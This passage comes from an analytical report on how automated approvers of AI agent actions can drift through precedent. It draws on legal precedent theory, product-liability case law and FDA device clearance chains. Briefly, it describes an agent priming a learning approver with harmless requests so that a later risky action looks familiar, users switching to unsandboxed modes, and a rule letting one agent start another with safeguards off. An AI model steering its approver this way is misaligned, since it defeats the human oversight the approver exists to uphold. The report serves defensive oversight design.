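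| Any case the stated reason covers | Fewer questions, because favourable factors outside the reason stop mattering | Cases without a favourable factor that mattered but went unstated |
| Any similar case | Fewest questions | Whatever a chain of small steps can reach |

The order is approximate, because a careless command pattern can reach further than any sensible test of similarity.

### Reach by command

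Codex uses the narrowest setting when a user wants to overrule its automatic reviewer. The user types "/approve" and picks one of up to ten recent denials. According to OpenAI, this allows one retry of that exact action in the same context and does not cover similar actions. The reviewer checks the retry too. It sees that the user has approved the action, but it can refuse again if its policy does not let users override that kind of denial.

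People who answered every request this way would get little else done. In the snapshot of 10,000 agent actions that Trębacz and colleagues describe, manual approval would have stopped the agent 720 times instead of three. The narrowest setting can also be less safe than a broader one, because asking more often can produce worse answers. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands as the number of prompts grew.

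GitLab, a platform for software development, chose the second setting for the riskier tools of its AI assistant, Duo. According to GitLab's *Duo should remember command/tool approvals*, a user who approves a tool for searching or reading files approves every use of it for the session. For tools that run commands or change files, an approval covers only the exact call. Duo stores a hash, a short code computed from the call, so a slightly different call has a different hash and needs new approval. GitLab later added wildcard approvals, which let a user approve, for example, every call to the package manager npm for a session. This change illustrates how repeated approval requests create pressure to widen a narrow setting, though it was not boundary creep, because GitLab made it deliberately.

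Even the exact same command can have different effects each time it runs. "python clean.py" does something new once the agent has edited clean.py, and "npm install" may fetch a newer version of a package than before. An approver that stores such a command should also store a hash of the script or a fixed version number, and require new approval if either changes.

For command patterns, OpenAI recommends rules that name a particular task, such as "cargo test", which runs a Rust program's tests. It advises against rules that name only a general tool, such as "python" or "curl", because these "often erase the very boundary Auto-review is meant to guard". A sizable minority of OpenAI's internal users made this mistake by allowing every command beginning with "python". Trębacz and colleagues also found a settings file that always allowed a command for starting another Codex agent with its approvals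 and sandbox switched off, which permitted anything the second agent might do.

Some interruptions can be removed without relying on precedent. If too many ordinary actions reach the reviewer, OpenAI suggests adjusting the sandbox, for instance by adding a scratch folder where the agent may write. A person then decides once, explicitly, what is routine, so the reviewer doesn't have to infer it from past approvals.

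### How courts limit a precedent

The last three settings in the table compare cases instead of commands, and courts face the same choice. In common-law systems, such as those of England and the United States, a decision can bind later courts. The *ratio decidendi*, Latin for "the reason for deciding", is the ground on which a court bases its decision. When the ratio of a binding precedent applies to a new case, the later court must follow the precedent or distinguish it.

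A court can distinguish an earlier case only by a reason that was absent from it. Mullins (2026), in *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent*, illustrates this with an invented dispute. An airline refuses to let a passenger bring a pet crocodile on board, even on a leash or in a cage, and a court finds no discrimination because the animal is a safety or hygiene risk. Another passenger then wants to bring a dog that poses a similar risk and is also restrained, but is an assistance animal. The second court may rule for this passenger because the dog is an assistance animal. It may not do so merely because the dog is restrained, since the crocodile was too and the first court still ruled for the airline.

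Courts also avoid precedents by reinterpreting them more narrowly. Suppose the second court rules for the passenger with the dog, and a third passenger arrives with an assistance dog that is not on a leash. The third court could say that the earlier ruling covered only assistance animals on a leash, although the second court never mentioned a leash. Mullins calls this restrictive reinterpretation. The House of Lords did this with the doctrine of common employment, which protected employers from liability when one employee injured another, by confining the older cases to employees engaged in the same activity.

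Legal theorists disagree about whether reinterpreting the reason for an earlier decision is a form of distinguishing. Mullins treats it as a limited kind of overruling. That seems the better view for an approver, because reinterpreting an old approval's reason changes what the approval permits in every later case, while distinguishing leaves its reach unchanged. Somebody with authority over the policy should therefore make that change.

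When the ratio of an earlier case does not apply, a court may still extend the result by analogy if the cases are alike in some way that seems important, but it doesn't have to. *Case Frames and Case-Based Arguments in Statutory Interpretation* (Araszkiewicz, 2024) lists questions that lawyers use to attack such arguments in civil-law countries, where earlier cases are usually persuasive but not binding. Lawyers can ask whether the shared feature is relevant, how the cases differ, whether another case shares more features with the current one but lacks the disputed conclusion, and whether the earlier case is too old to matter.

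Asking the first two questions would have exposed the error with the contractor's bucket, because nothing the two requests shared affected who could read the copy. Analogy is still the setting that allows chains, and the product-liability cases that led to *MacPherson v. Buick* are a famous example of such a chain.

### The result model and the reason model

The philosopher John Horty has precisely defined two ways a precedent can bind. Both definitions use the set X of recorded factors present in a past request, where X⁺ is the set of factors in X that favour approval and X⁻ is the set of those against it. A case consists of X, the outcome, and the decision-maker's stated reason R for that outcome. R must contain only factors in X that favoured the outcome.

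The result model ignores R. A new request Y is at least as strong for approval as X if

X⁺ ⊆ Y⁺ and Y⁻ ⊆ X⁻,

where ⊆ means "is contained in". In words, Y has every favourable factor that X had and no unfavourable factor that X lacked. If someone approved X, the precedent forces approval of Y. This is the a fortiori setting.

Under the reason model, whoever approved X for reason R judged that R outweighed X⁻, the set of all factors against approval that were present. The case therefore ranks every set of favourable factors that contains R above every subset of X⁻. A collection of cases is inconsistent if it ranks one set both above and below another. A new decision is permissible if adding it, with its reason, to a consistent collection creates no inconsistency. Approval is required if no denial would be permissible. In *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law*, Horty argues that courts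 are best understood as gradually building such a ranking of reasons together, rather than making and amending rules.

For approvals, the definition reduces to a short test, which Liu, Lorini and colleagues (2022), in *Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers*, state in logical form. A past approval forces a new one if

R ⊆ Y⁺ and Y⁻ ⊆ X⁻.

The new request must satisfy the stated reason and have no additional factor against it. This test differs from the result model's only in replacing X⁺ with R. If the stated reason includes every favourable factor that was present, the two tests are the same, which is why Liu and colleagues treat the result model as a special case of the reason model.

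Suppose a user asks an agent to shorten a timeout on the company's live website. The agent proposes the change, and the responsible engineer approves it. The record lists two factors in favour, "reversible" and "named by the user", and one against, "touches production" (the live system). The engineer's stated reason is "reversible". The agent later proposes two more changes that the user never mentioned.

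| New action | Factors for | Factors against | Result model | Reason model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change how much detail the live site logs | Reversible | Touches production | Open | Must approve |
| Rename a live table of customer addresses | Reversible | Touches production; contains personal data | Open | Open |

The result model leaves the decision on the logging change open because that change lacks "named by the user", a factor that favoured approving the timeout change. The reason model forces approval because "reversible" applies to the logging change too, and the engineer has already ranked that factor above "touches production", the only factor against approval.

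Renaming the table involves personal data, a factor the engineer did not weigh, so neither model requires approval. The approver can deny the request without contradicting the engineer, but under the reason model the denial must rest at least partly on the personal data. A denial based only on "touches production" would reverse the engineer's ranking.

A still wider version does not compare unfavourable factors. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2025) describes a "strict model" in which a precedent binds whenever its stated reason applies. Under that model, the approver would have to let the agent rename the table because the change is reversible. A command rule for "python" has the same structure, since it applies whatever else is true of the command.

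The choice of model greatly changes how many situations one approval settles. Suppose the approver records eight yes-or-no factors, four for approval and four against, so there are 2⁸ = 256 combinations. Under the result model, a new request must have the two favourable factors of the timeout change and lack the three unfavourable ones that the timeout change lacked. The other three factors can vary, so the approval settles 2³ = 8 combinations. The reason model requires only one of the two favourable factors, but the same three unfavourable ones must still be absent. Four factors can then vary, and the approval settles 16 combinations. The strict model requires only the one favourable factor, so seven can vary and the approval settles 128 combinations, half of the total. Real requests don't spread evenly across the combinations, so these figures don't predict how often an approver would interrupt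 anyone.

Under the reason model, a shorter reason covers more actions, which is awkward because busy people write short reasons. The engineer may have written "reversible" and thought it too obvious to add that the user had asked for the change. A company that wants to use stated reasons should therefore show approvers examples of what else their reasons would cover. If it doesn't, the result model is the safer way to interpret a hasty approval.

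Later decision-makers can also narrow a stated reason by reinterpreting it. Mullins proves that if they may add to it any favourable factor present in the original case, the reason model can collapse into the result model. It cannot become weaker than that, because decisions that follow a fortiori from the precedent stay forced under every such reinterpretation.

Both models define when a precedent settles a case. When none does, a court may decide either way, which is how the law grows. An automated approver with the same freedom could widen the permitted region with each open case. To keep each approval to a fortiori reach, the approver must rely on precedent only when it requires approval, and send every other case to the written rule or to a person.

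### Why forced approvals cannot widen the region

An approver that follows this instruction can make any number of approvals without boundary creep, as long as its factors are right. The proof relies on "at least as strong as" being transitive, which "similar enough" is not. The notation X ≤ Y means that Y is at least as strong for approval as X.

1. If X ≤ Y, then X⁺ ⊆ Y⁺ and Y⁻ ⊆ X⁻.
2. If Y ≤ Z, then Y⁺ ⊆ Z⁺ and Z⁻ ⊆ Y⁻.
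3. Together these give X⁺ ⊆ Z⁺ and Z⁻ ⊆ X⁻, so X ≤ Z.

Suppose that X is a founding approval, and that the approver allows Y because X ≤ Y and stores Y as a new precedent. Any later request Z that Y could force satisfies Y ≤ Z, and therefore X ≤ Z, so X already forced approval of Z without Y. Storing Y adds nothing to the permitted region, and the same argument applies to every later approval. In the earlier model of creep by similarity, ten bold requests were enough to reach harmful actions, whereas here even a million would not move the boundary set by the founding approvals.

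The argument also works for quantities. *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning* (van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues, 2024) uses factors that can take ordered values, and counts one case as at least as strong as another if it is at least as strong on every factor. If an engineer has approved a copy of a log with one access token for 40 readers, the approval covers the same copy for 30 readers but not for 41. The heap argument can't start, because a precedent covers only cases that are at least as safe. The approval also doesn't cover a copy with two tokens for 30 readers, because the extra token makes it riskier even though fewer people can read it.

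Van Woerkom and colleagues call a case a landmark if no other case in the collection forces its outcome, and they prove that the landmarks alone force everything the whole collection forces. This can make a collection much easier to audit, though not always. A dataset of 8,124 mushroom descriptions, labelled edible or poisonous, had only 23 landmarks, but a dataset of 7,010 telephone customers had 6,009 with one method of ordering the factors. If an approver is meant to allow only what its founding approvals force, an automated approval that becomes a landmark while those founding approvals remain in the collection shows that the approver has gone beyond its precedents.

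The proof covers only approvals. *When Precedents Clash* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2024) shows that a fortiori relevance is not transitive when a collection of precedents contains both approvals and denials. An approval can be relevant to a second request that someone nevertheless denies. That denial then supports denying a third request, to which the original approval may not be relevant. An inconsistent collection can even require both approving and denying the same request. English courts settle such conflicts by the rank of the court and the date of the decision. An automated approver can simply refer a conflict to a person.

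The reason model keeps the same guarantee only if each automated approval inherits the reason of its precedent. Suppose the agent proposes a change to the live site that is both reversible and small, where "small" is a recorded factor in favour. The engineer's earlier approval requires the approver to allow this one. If the approver records "small" as its reason, it creates a precedent for small changes to production that are *not* reversible, which the engineer's approval never covered. The collection of precedents remains consistent, so Horty's consistency test doesn't detect the change. The same kind of shift occurred from orange to banana to cigar. The simplest precaution is either to copy the original reason or not to store automated approvals as precedents.

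### What the a fortiori setting leaves undecided

This guarantee leaves many cases undecided. The master's thesis *Combining A Fortiori Reasoning and a Similarity Measure in Case-Based Reasoning* identifies this problem in a fortiori reasoning and adds a similarity measure to settle those cases. But if an approver stores the approvals it made by similarity, the next a fortiori comparison can start from one of them, and the boundary moves again.

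Adding more precedents won't settle every request. Van Woerkom and colleagues prove this for a pair of factors that can grow without limit, and their construction is easy to adapt. For any finite list of past decisions, one can invent a request that is more favourable on one factor than every denied case and less favourable on another than every approved case. The past decisions then force neither approval nor denial. Such requests can always turn up, so someone has to remain available to decide them.

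A bad founding approval is a more serious problem, because the proof preserves the boundary even if it is in the wrong place. The worst mistakes are approvals of actions with almost nothing in their favour and many factors against them, since nearly every other action has at least as strong a case. Van Woerkom and colleagues found an extreme example in US data on reoffending. A 49-year-old woman with no earlier offences and no days in jail was charged with a misdemeanour and went on to reoffend. Most other people in the data looked at least as likely to reoffend on every factor, so her record forced a prediction of reoffending for about 85% of the 5,873 cases. The record wasn't necessarily an error, but treating it as a binding precedent put it in conflict with many other cases, and only 8% of the cases were consistent with all the others.

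An approver can guard against this by counting, before it accepts a founding approval, how many past requests that approval would require it to allow. If the approval would allow most of the requests that people have previously denied, someone should review it again.

### Missing factors and wrong values

The main objection to a fortiori approval is that the list of factors may omit a difference that matters. The approver compares only descriptions of actions, so it can't distinguish two different actions that have the same description. If nobody recorded whether only employees can read a destination, the contractor's bucket has exactly the same factors as the team's bucket. The precedent then requires the approver to allow an action that the engineer would have refused, and the log leaves the company even though no recorded factor has changed.

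New kinds of action make this worse. Suppose an agent that used to edit code gains the ability to pay invoices. A list of factors written for code won't include spending money. The payment may be "named by the user" and doesn't touch production, so its case for approval looks stronger than that of many changes people have approved. The comparison leaves out any danger that nobody foresaw when writing the list, so the payment passes.

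Missing inputs can also make sound decisions look arbitrary. *A case-based-reasoning analysis of the COMPAS dataset* (van Woerkom et al., 2024) examined risk scores from COMPAS, a program that US courts use to assess defendants. The scores appeared highly inconsistent, which the paper attributes to important inputs missing from the dataset. An approver's developer can use similar inconsistency to look for missing factors. When two careful people decide differently about requests with identical listed factors, they may be responding to something the list leaves out.

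One reply to the objection is to let people correct the list. Odekerken and Bex, in *Towards Transparent Human-in-the-Loop*, propose a system that suggests corrections to the factors behind a decision and lets a human analyst add new ones. This helps only once somebody notices that a factor is missing. A company can reduce the risk of missing one by refusing to apply old precedents to a new tool until a person has reviewed the list for that tool.

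When someone adds a factor, the old cases have no recorded value for it. A cautious approver fills in whichever value gives the precedent less reach. It assumes that an old approval had the new favourable factor and lacked the new unfavourable one, and it assumes the opposite about a new request until it has checked. Some old approvals will then cover less than they should, so the approver will ask a few extra questions.

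The wording of a factor matters for the same reason. Mullins warns that missing information about a fact is not evidence that the fact is absent. If the list contains "outsiders can read the destination" as a factor against approval, an approver that doesn't check will treat the destination as safe. If the list instead contains "only employees can read the destination" as a factor in favour, the new request will lack a factor that the precedent had if the approver doesn't check, and the result model will send the request to a person. The reason model will do so only if that factor is part of the stated reason.

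Checking every fact would be slow, and an approver doesn't always need to. *Precedent-based reasoning with incomplete information for human-in-the-loop decision support* (2024) gives methods for identifying when an outcome is stable, meaning that no further information could change it, and which missing facts are still relevant. If an approver must refuse to send a log outside the company whatever the log contains, it doesn't need to open the file, but it should if the decision depends on whether the log contains customer names.

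Wrong values are harder to deal with than missing ones. An approver may mark the deletion of a code branch as reversible because developers can often restore branches, even though no other copy of this one exists. "Reversible" is also vague. If the approver applies the word by comparing an action with actions it previously called reversible, the chain of resemblance starts again inside the factor, where the proof does not apply. Factors that ordinary software can check, such as whether a verified backup exists or who has permission to read a folder, are much less prone to this problem.

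Even correct values can mislead if factors interact. Van Woerkom and colleagues note that the result model treats each factor as independent, so more factors in favour always make a case stronger. Suppose "passes through the leak scanner" and "encrypted" both count in favour of sending a file. A scanner can't read an encrypted file, so the scan is worthless, yet the model treats the encrypted transfer as a stronger case than one that somebody approved with the scan alone. Replacing the pair with the factor that matters, "the scanner has read the contents and found nothing", fixes this.

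These replies make the objection manageable for familiar tools whose properties can be checked, but not for actions whose dangers are still unknown. For those, it is sensible for an approval to cover only a single use of the exact action approved.

### Precedents that the Supreme Court stopped extending

The US Supreme Court has given some of its own precedents an even narrower reach than a fortiori. In *Bivens v. Six Unknown Named Agents* (1971), it let a man sue federal narcotics agents for damages after they searched his home and arrested him without a warrant, although no statute authorized the suit. It allowed two more such suits, one by a woman whom a congressman had dismissed because of her sex (*Davis v. Passman*, 1979) and one over a federal prisoner who died after officials failed to treat his asthma properly (*Carlson v. Green*, 1980). After that, the Court refused every request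 to extend the series.

*Ziglar v. Abbasi* (2017), a case about people detained after the attacks of September 11, 2001, turned this reluctance into a test. A case arises in a new context if it differs in any meaningful way from the three early ones. A difference in the officers' rank or the constitutional right at stake can be enough. In a new context, a court must ask whether there are reasons to leave the matter to Congress. The Supreme Court conceded that one claim, against a prison warden, was very close to *Carlson*, but held that even a modest step beyond the earlier cases counts as an extension.

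In *Egbert v. Boule* (2022), the Court made refusal nearly automatic. An innkeeper near the Canadian border accused a Border Patrol agent of coming onto his property and throwing him to the ground. The Court held that judges must refuse a new kind of suit if there is any reason to think Congress might be better placed to create it. It rejected the innkeeper's claim even though the case resembled *Bivens*, and noted that it had turned down eleven such extensions in 42 years.

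An a fortiori rule would allow more claims than the *Bivens* test, because it ignores differences that make the new case stronger, while the *Bivens* test counts differences in either direction. In *Goldey v. Fields* (2025), the Court refused to let a federal prisoner sue guards for beating him, although *Carlson* had allowed a suit over medical neglect. Many people would think a deliberate beating is at least as strong a ground for damages as neglect, but under the Court's test, it was enough that the claim was different.

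The test stops a chain of precedent without overruling the cases that began it. Critics object that it freezes the law as it stood in 1980 and makes a person's remedy depend on which three disputes reached the Court first. Justice Sotomayor, dissenting in part in *Egbert*, thought the innkeeper's claim of excessive force was essentially the same as the claim in *Bivens*. Justice Gorsuch agreed with the outcome but wanted the Court to admit that it would reject any new claim. Judge Don Willett of a federal appeals court complained in 2021 that the precedents left people brutalised by federal officers with almost no remedy.

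The Court defends its position by saying that creating new suits is Congress's job. That is a good reason for judges to stop, but it leaves injured people without a remedy unless Congress acts, and when the Court decided *Egbert*, Congress had not created a general right to sue individual federal officers for such violations. A company that freezes its approver's precedents needs a person with the authority and the time to make new founding approvals. Without one, users are likely to work around the refusals. Trębacz and colleagues report that frustrated Codex users switch to Full Access mode, in which the sandbox blocks nothing.

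## Three recorded chains of approval: product liability, medical devices and shuttle launches

The Supreme Court halted the *Bivens* series after three cases. Other institutions have let a series of approvals run for decades, and some kept records detailed enough to trace each step. Judges in New York extended a rule about mislabelled poison until it covered cars. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears most new medical devices because they resemble devices already on sale. NASA, the US space agency, kept launching the space shuttle after hot gas had damaged its booster seals on earlier flights.

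This section uses examples from human institutions because their chains of approval are well documented. These examples don't show how often such chains go wrong, and an AI approver may respond to precedent differently from a judge or an engineer.

### Product liability: from poison to cars

In the nineteenth century, a manufacturer who made something carelessly was usually liable only to the person who had bought it from him. In the leading English case, *Winterbottom v. Wright* (1842), the court rejected a claim by the injured driver of a mail coach because the contractor who maintained the coach had made his promise to the postmaster-general, not to the driver. Lord Abinger, one of the judges, feared that otherwise anyone hurt on the road could sue.

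*Thomas v. Winchester* (1852) made an exception. A dealer had put a dandelion label on a jar of belladonna, a deadly poison, and sold it to a druggist. A physician then prescribed dandelion for Mary Ann Thomas, and her husband bought some from the druggist, according to the text of the case in CALI's *Developments in Tort Law and Early Products Liability Law*. New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, held the dealer liable because the false label had put human life in imminent danger. Chief Judge Ruggles wrote that the exception would not cover a man who builds a wagon badly. If the wagon overturns on someone who hired it from a later owner, the injured person cannot sue the builder.

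Edward Levi, a legal scholar and later US attorney general, traced the growth of this exception in *An Introduction to Legal Reasoning* (1949). The main New York cases were these:

| Case | Product | What counted in the comparison | Maker liable to a stranger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Thomas v. Winchester* (1852) | Mislabelled poison | More dangerous to others than a bad wagon | Yes |
| *Loop v. Litchfield* (1870) | Balance wheel for a saw | Less dangerous than poison; it lasted five years, and the buyer knew of the defect | No |
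| *Losee v. Clute* (1873) | Steam boiler | Like the balance wheel, a remote risk; the buyer had tested the boiler | No |
| *Devlin v. Smith* (1882) | Painters' scaffold, 90 feet high | Like poison, a deadly danger to people the builder knew would use it | Yes |
| *Statler v. Ray* (1909) | Large coffee urn | Likely to endanger many people if badly made | Yes |
| *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916) | Car with a defective wheel | Like the scaffold and the urn | Yes |

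Levi calls this reasoning by example. A judge sees a similarity between two cases, states the rule contained in the earlier one, and applies it to the new one. The rule changes as judges apply it, because each decision affects which similarities matter next time. Levi thinks legal categories tend to go through three stages. Judges search for a phrase, spend years sorting cases into and out of it, and drop it when the decided cases no longer fit.

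Judges in these cases used the phrase "imminently dangerous" or "inherently dangerous". Either phrase fits poison, but a coffee urn, like a great many products, is dangerous only if somebody makes it badly. Once the category included coffee urns, judges could not easily explain why it left out cars.

Donald MacPherson had bought his Buick from a dealer, so he had no contract with the manufacturer. He was injured when a wheel made of defective wood collapsed. Cardozo (1916) wrote the opinion that held Buick liable in *MacPherson v Buick Motor Co*. He read the early refusals narrowly, confining *Losee* to "its special facts", and the later approvals broadly. He accepted that the scaffold and urn cases might have extended the original exception, but wrote that if so, "this court is committed to the extension".

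An approver undergoing boundary creep would reason in the same way. But Cardozo then replaced the old category with a new rule. A manufacturer must take care if its product is reasonably certain to endanger life when badly made and it knows that people other than the buyer will use the product without testing it again. The danger must be probable, not merely possible. Cardozo expressly left open whether the makers of parts, such as the wheel company, also owed this duty.

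Chief Judge Willard Bartlett, the only dissenter, objected that the court had never gone so far. The court in *Thomas v. Winchester* had used a badly built wagon as its example of no liability. MacPherson had been driving at eight miles an hour, and Bartlett could not see why a bad wheel was more dangerous on a car at that speed than on a carriage. He thought the legislature should change the old rule if it didn't suit cars. Bartlett was right that the limit had disappeared, much as Volokh warns that later judges may keep a permission and drop its limit.

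The court could have refused to widen the rule at any link in the chain, and it did so twice, in 1870 and 1873. Unlike the firm denial in the numerical model of creep, these refusals didn't hold the boundary in place, because later judges were free to explain them away. The legislature could also have widened the rule itself or reversed the court.

Most lawyers now think the result was good. Buick could have found the defect by a reasonable inspection, and the old rule protected only the dealer, the one person almost certain not to use the car. Britain's House of Lords cited *MacPherson* when it adopted a similar duty in *Donoghue v. Stevenson* (1932), and other American states followed over several decades. *One Step Forward, Two Steps Back* (Van Detta, 2026) argues that progress was uneven even in New York, where mid-level appeal courts slowed it. The decision was hard on Buick, which had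 bought 80,000 wheels from the same supplier without a known case of defective wood.

Levi and Cardozo both defend such extensions as the way judges learn from new cases. Levi argues that legal categories must stay ambiguous to admit new ideas. Nobody in 1852 could have listed the products that would endanger strangers in 1916, and each lawsuit gave judges a new example to test the category against. In *The Nature of the Judicial Process* (1921), Cardozo endorses the jurist Munroe Smith's description of legal rules as working hypotheses that courts keep retesting. A strict a fortiori rule would have prevented this learning, since a coffee urn is a weaker case for liability than a jar of poison.

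Their argument depends on features of a court that an automated approver usually lacks. In each case, a defendant paid a lawyer to argue against the extension, whereas an approver typically gets its account of a request from the agent seeking approval. The Court of Appeals also had the authority to restate the rule, and it published its reasons, so critics could attack them. The argument therefore supports giving a policy's owner a collection of borderline cases and asking whether the rule is too narrow, but not letting the approver widen the rule one request at a time.

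### Medical devices: comparison with an earlier device

Many medical devices were already on sale in the US when Congress set up a system to regulate them in 1976. The law sorted devices into three classes, from low risk (class I, such as toothbrushes) to high risk (class III). High-risk devices were meant to go through premarket approval, a review of safety and effectiveness that requires clinical data. Most others could take an easier route known as 510(k), after a section of the statute. Under 510(k), the FDA clears a device if it is "substantially equivalent" to one legally on the market, called its predicate.

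To be substantially equivalent, a device must have the same intended use as its predicate and either the same technological characteristics or different ones that raise no different questions of safety and effectiveness. If the characteristics differ, the manufacturer must provide data showing that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate. Once the FDA has cleared a device, it can serve as the predicate for the next. New kinds of low- to moderate-risk device with no predicate can take a separate route called De Novo, and *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* notes that these can then become predicates too.

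Like the a fortiori test, this test would prevent creep if every comparison were accurate, because the newest device would then be at least as safe as the oldest. But reviewers can miss small differences. If each clearance overlooks a 5% rise in the failure rate, the rate after ten generations is 63% higher than the original (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63), although no device was much worse than its predicate. Even accurate comparisons don't show that the newest device is safe if nobody ever established that the oldest one was.

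Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013), in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant*, found both a weak starting point and a faulty comparison in the history of the ASR XL, an artificial hip made by DePuy. The FDA cleared it in July 2008 without a clinical study. The researchers used the agency's database and documents from its freedom of information office to trace the implant's ancestry through 95 devices, including 52 hip sockets or socket parts, over more than five decades.

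The chain went back to three metal-on-metal hips in use before 1976: the McKee-Farrar, the Ring and the Sivash. Surgeons had long since stopped using them because patients needed repeat surgery far more often than patients with other hips. These three hips entered the chain because they were on sale when the law changed, so the chain had no founding approval in this report's sense.

DePuy had also compared different features of the ASR XL with different predicates, according to *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013), published by RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation. Regulators call this a split predicate. The implant's surface, metal-on-metal contact and large ball each resembled something in an earlier device, but no earlier device had combined all three. Under the a fortiori test, the case would have gone to a person,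 because no single precedent covered it.

The Australian registry gave the first warning about the ASR XL in September 2008, two months after the device was cleared in the US. In 2010, the joint registry for England and Wales reported that about 13% of ASR XL patients had needed repeat surgery within five years, more than four times the rate for all hip replacements. DePuy recalled the device worldwide that year.

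The FDA could have broken the chain by requiring premarket approval. In 1990 Congress told it to schedule that change for the high-risk devices still using the 510(k) route, but the agency had not finished by December 2012. It imposed the requirement on metal-on-metal total hips in 2016. Premarket approval would not have guaranteed a good trial. Redberg told her university that even this stricter process doesn't always involve randomised trials (UCSF, 2013). One hip is also a poor sample, because the researchers picked a device that had already failed.

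The Institute of Medicine, an independent body that advises the US government, reviewed the whole 510(k) process in *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011). It concluded that the process could not reliably screen devices for safety and effectiveness, because Congress had designed it to judge equivalence to earlier devices and nobody had systematically assessed the original ones. It recommended replacing the process instead of amending it further. It did not claim that the devices on the market were generally unsafe, and it found too little information to say how well the process protected patients.

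### Do bad predicates lead to bad devices?

Two large studies examined whether predicates are linked to later recalls. Recalls, like devices, are divided into three classes, but a Class I recall is the most serious kind and means a high probability of grave harm or death. *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (Kadakia, Dhruva and colleagues, 2023) examined 156 devices with a Class I recall between 2017 and 2021. It identified predicates for 127 of them, and 56 of those (44%) had used a predicate that itself had a Class I recall.

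They also found that 104 of the recalled devices had served as predicates for a total of 265 later ones. Compared with matched controls, devices with a recalled predicate had 6.4 times the risk of a Class I recall (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 11.4). The absolute risk may still be low. *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* (Dhawan, Boric and colleagues, 2026), which covered a different group of devices, found Class I recalls for only 11 of 3,194, or 0.3%.

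Everhart, Sen and colleagues (2023), in *Association Between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices*, analysed 35,176 devices that the FDA cleared between 2003 and 2018. Manufacturers had recalled 11.4% of them by the end of 2020, counting Class I and Class II recalls. The probability of recall was 9.3 percentage points higher for devices whose predicates had three or more ongoing recalls than for those whose predicates had none. But fewer than 1% of devices had predicates with that many ongoing recalls, and 94% cited no predicate with an ongoing recall.

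A device's recall probability was slightly lower, by 0.8 points, when its newest predicate was one standard deviation older. This may be because faults in an older predicate have had more time to emerge, or because simpler or slower-changing products cite older predicates.

Neither study can show that copying a faulty predicate caused the later recall, because some kinds of device are harder to make safe, and matching or statistical adjustment may not fully account for those differences. The association is still a good reason to check what happened to a precedent after its approval. An approver that retrieves an old case should be able to see whether that action later caused an incident.

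### How far predicate chains travel

Lefkovich and Rothenberg (2023), in *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, study the gradual change that builds up through repeated clearances. They traced the ancestry of the da Vinci Si, a surgical robot cleared in 2009, through a network of 50 devices in 15 FDA product codes, which group devices by use and technology. The ancestors include cryosurgical probes, which destroy tissue by freezing it, and a surgical sponge.

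The biggest jumps occurred when one device combined several established ones. Lefkovich and Rothenberg suggest that companies could also seek clearance for small "step" devices mainly to use them as predicates for a later "leap". An agent could do the same to an approver that learns from its own decisions, by first requesting a harmless action to make its intended one look familiar. This can also happen unintentionally, because ordinary work proceeds in small steps too.

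A long chain isn't necessarily dangerous. Lefkovich and Rothenberg note that the da Vinci had been on the market for more than 15 years without a major recall, and argue that devices can't improve without some creep. Their method can be used to find creep, but not to determine whether it did harm. A change of product code can also be administrative.

Researchers have also mapped larger families of devices. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* traces 77 new meshes back through 771 links between devices and their predicates. *Mapping the genealogy of medical device predicates in the United States* uses text similarity as a rough measure of equivalence, and suggests that the FDA's standard may not have loosened since 2003. Even if a constant standard has kept each step small, the steps can still add up to a long drift, as in the numerical model.

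Software that uses AI to read medical images provides the clearest examples of a changing basis for comparison. *Beyond the Black Box* (Youssef, Fronk and colleagues, 2024) traced 98 such products. The 67 that sort urgent scans descended from one original device, and the six that only detect abnormalities descended from another. Neither family had any mismatch in function. The remaining 25, which help with diagnosis, came from two ancestors and had drifted much further from them.

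One ancestor, OsteoDetect, detects bone fractures. Transpara, which looks for breast lesions on mammograms, was cleared by comparison with it, and eight later breast-lesion detectors relied on Transpara in the same way. In the other family, EchoGo Pro looks for coronary artery disease on ultrasound, and its maker claimed it was equivalent to a program that looks for breast lesions on ultrasound. The two programs use the same imaging method but examine different organs for different diseases.

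These mismatches may be less serious than they look. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* explains that the choice of predicate determines a device's product class and the special controls it must meet. A submission can also include clinical tests of the new device itself, so a breast detector with a fracture detector as its predicate may still have been tested on mammograms. But the public usually can't check. Youssef and colleagues found peer-reviewed publications for only 13 of the 98 products, and more than half of the FDA summaries left out how the developers had determined the correct answers.

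Other surveys find similar changes of task. *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices* (2023) reports that more than a third of AI devices cleared between 2019 and 2021 had a predicate without AI, and that in radiology the task often changed along the chain. It also reports that only a few recalls might have involved the AI components. *The landscape of artificial intelligence-enabled medical devices* examines 24 intensive-care devices on the 510(k) route and names three whose predicates were for different conditions, body parts and types of image.

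AI devices also tend to rely on recent predicates. Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, examined the 159 AI devices that the FDA cleared through 510(k) in 2024. The median predicate had been on the market for only 2.2 years. Of the 141 different main predicates, 137 had themselves been cleared through 510(k) by comparison with an earlier device, and only four had come through De Novo.

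### The FDA's defence and its newer rules

The FDA has argued that the law limits which predicates it can reject. Jeffrey Shuren, then head of its device centre, said in 2012 that the agency had to accept an eligible predicate unless the FDA or a court had ordered the older device off the market. A voluntary recall was not enough, according to RAPS. The agency also doesn't rely on the comparison alone. *Image Quality in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that manufacturers must monitor and report harm after a device goes on sale and recall faulty products. When the Institute of Medicine proposed replacing the 510(k) process, Shuren answered that the FDA did not think it should be eliminated.

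The legal point is persuasive for clearances, but it also shows a weakness in the design. A reviewer could see that a predicate had performed badly and still lack the power to reject it. Monitoring after sale caught the hip implant's problems only after surgeons had implanted it in thousands of people. An approver of agent actions faces the same problem when an action cannot be undone, such as sending data outside the company.

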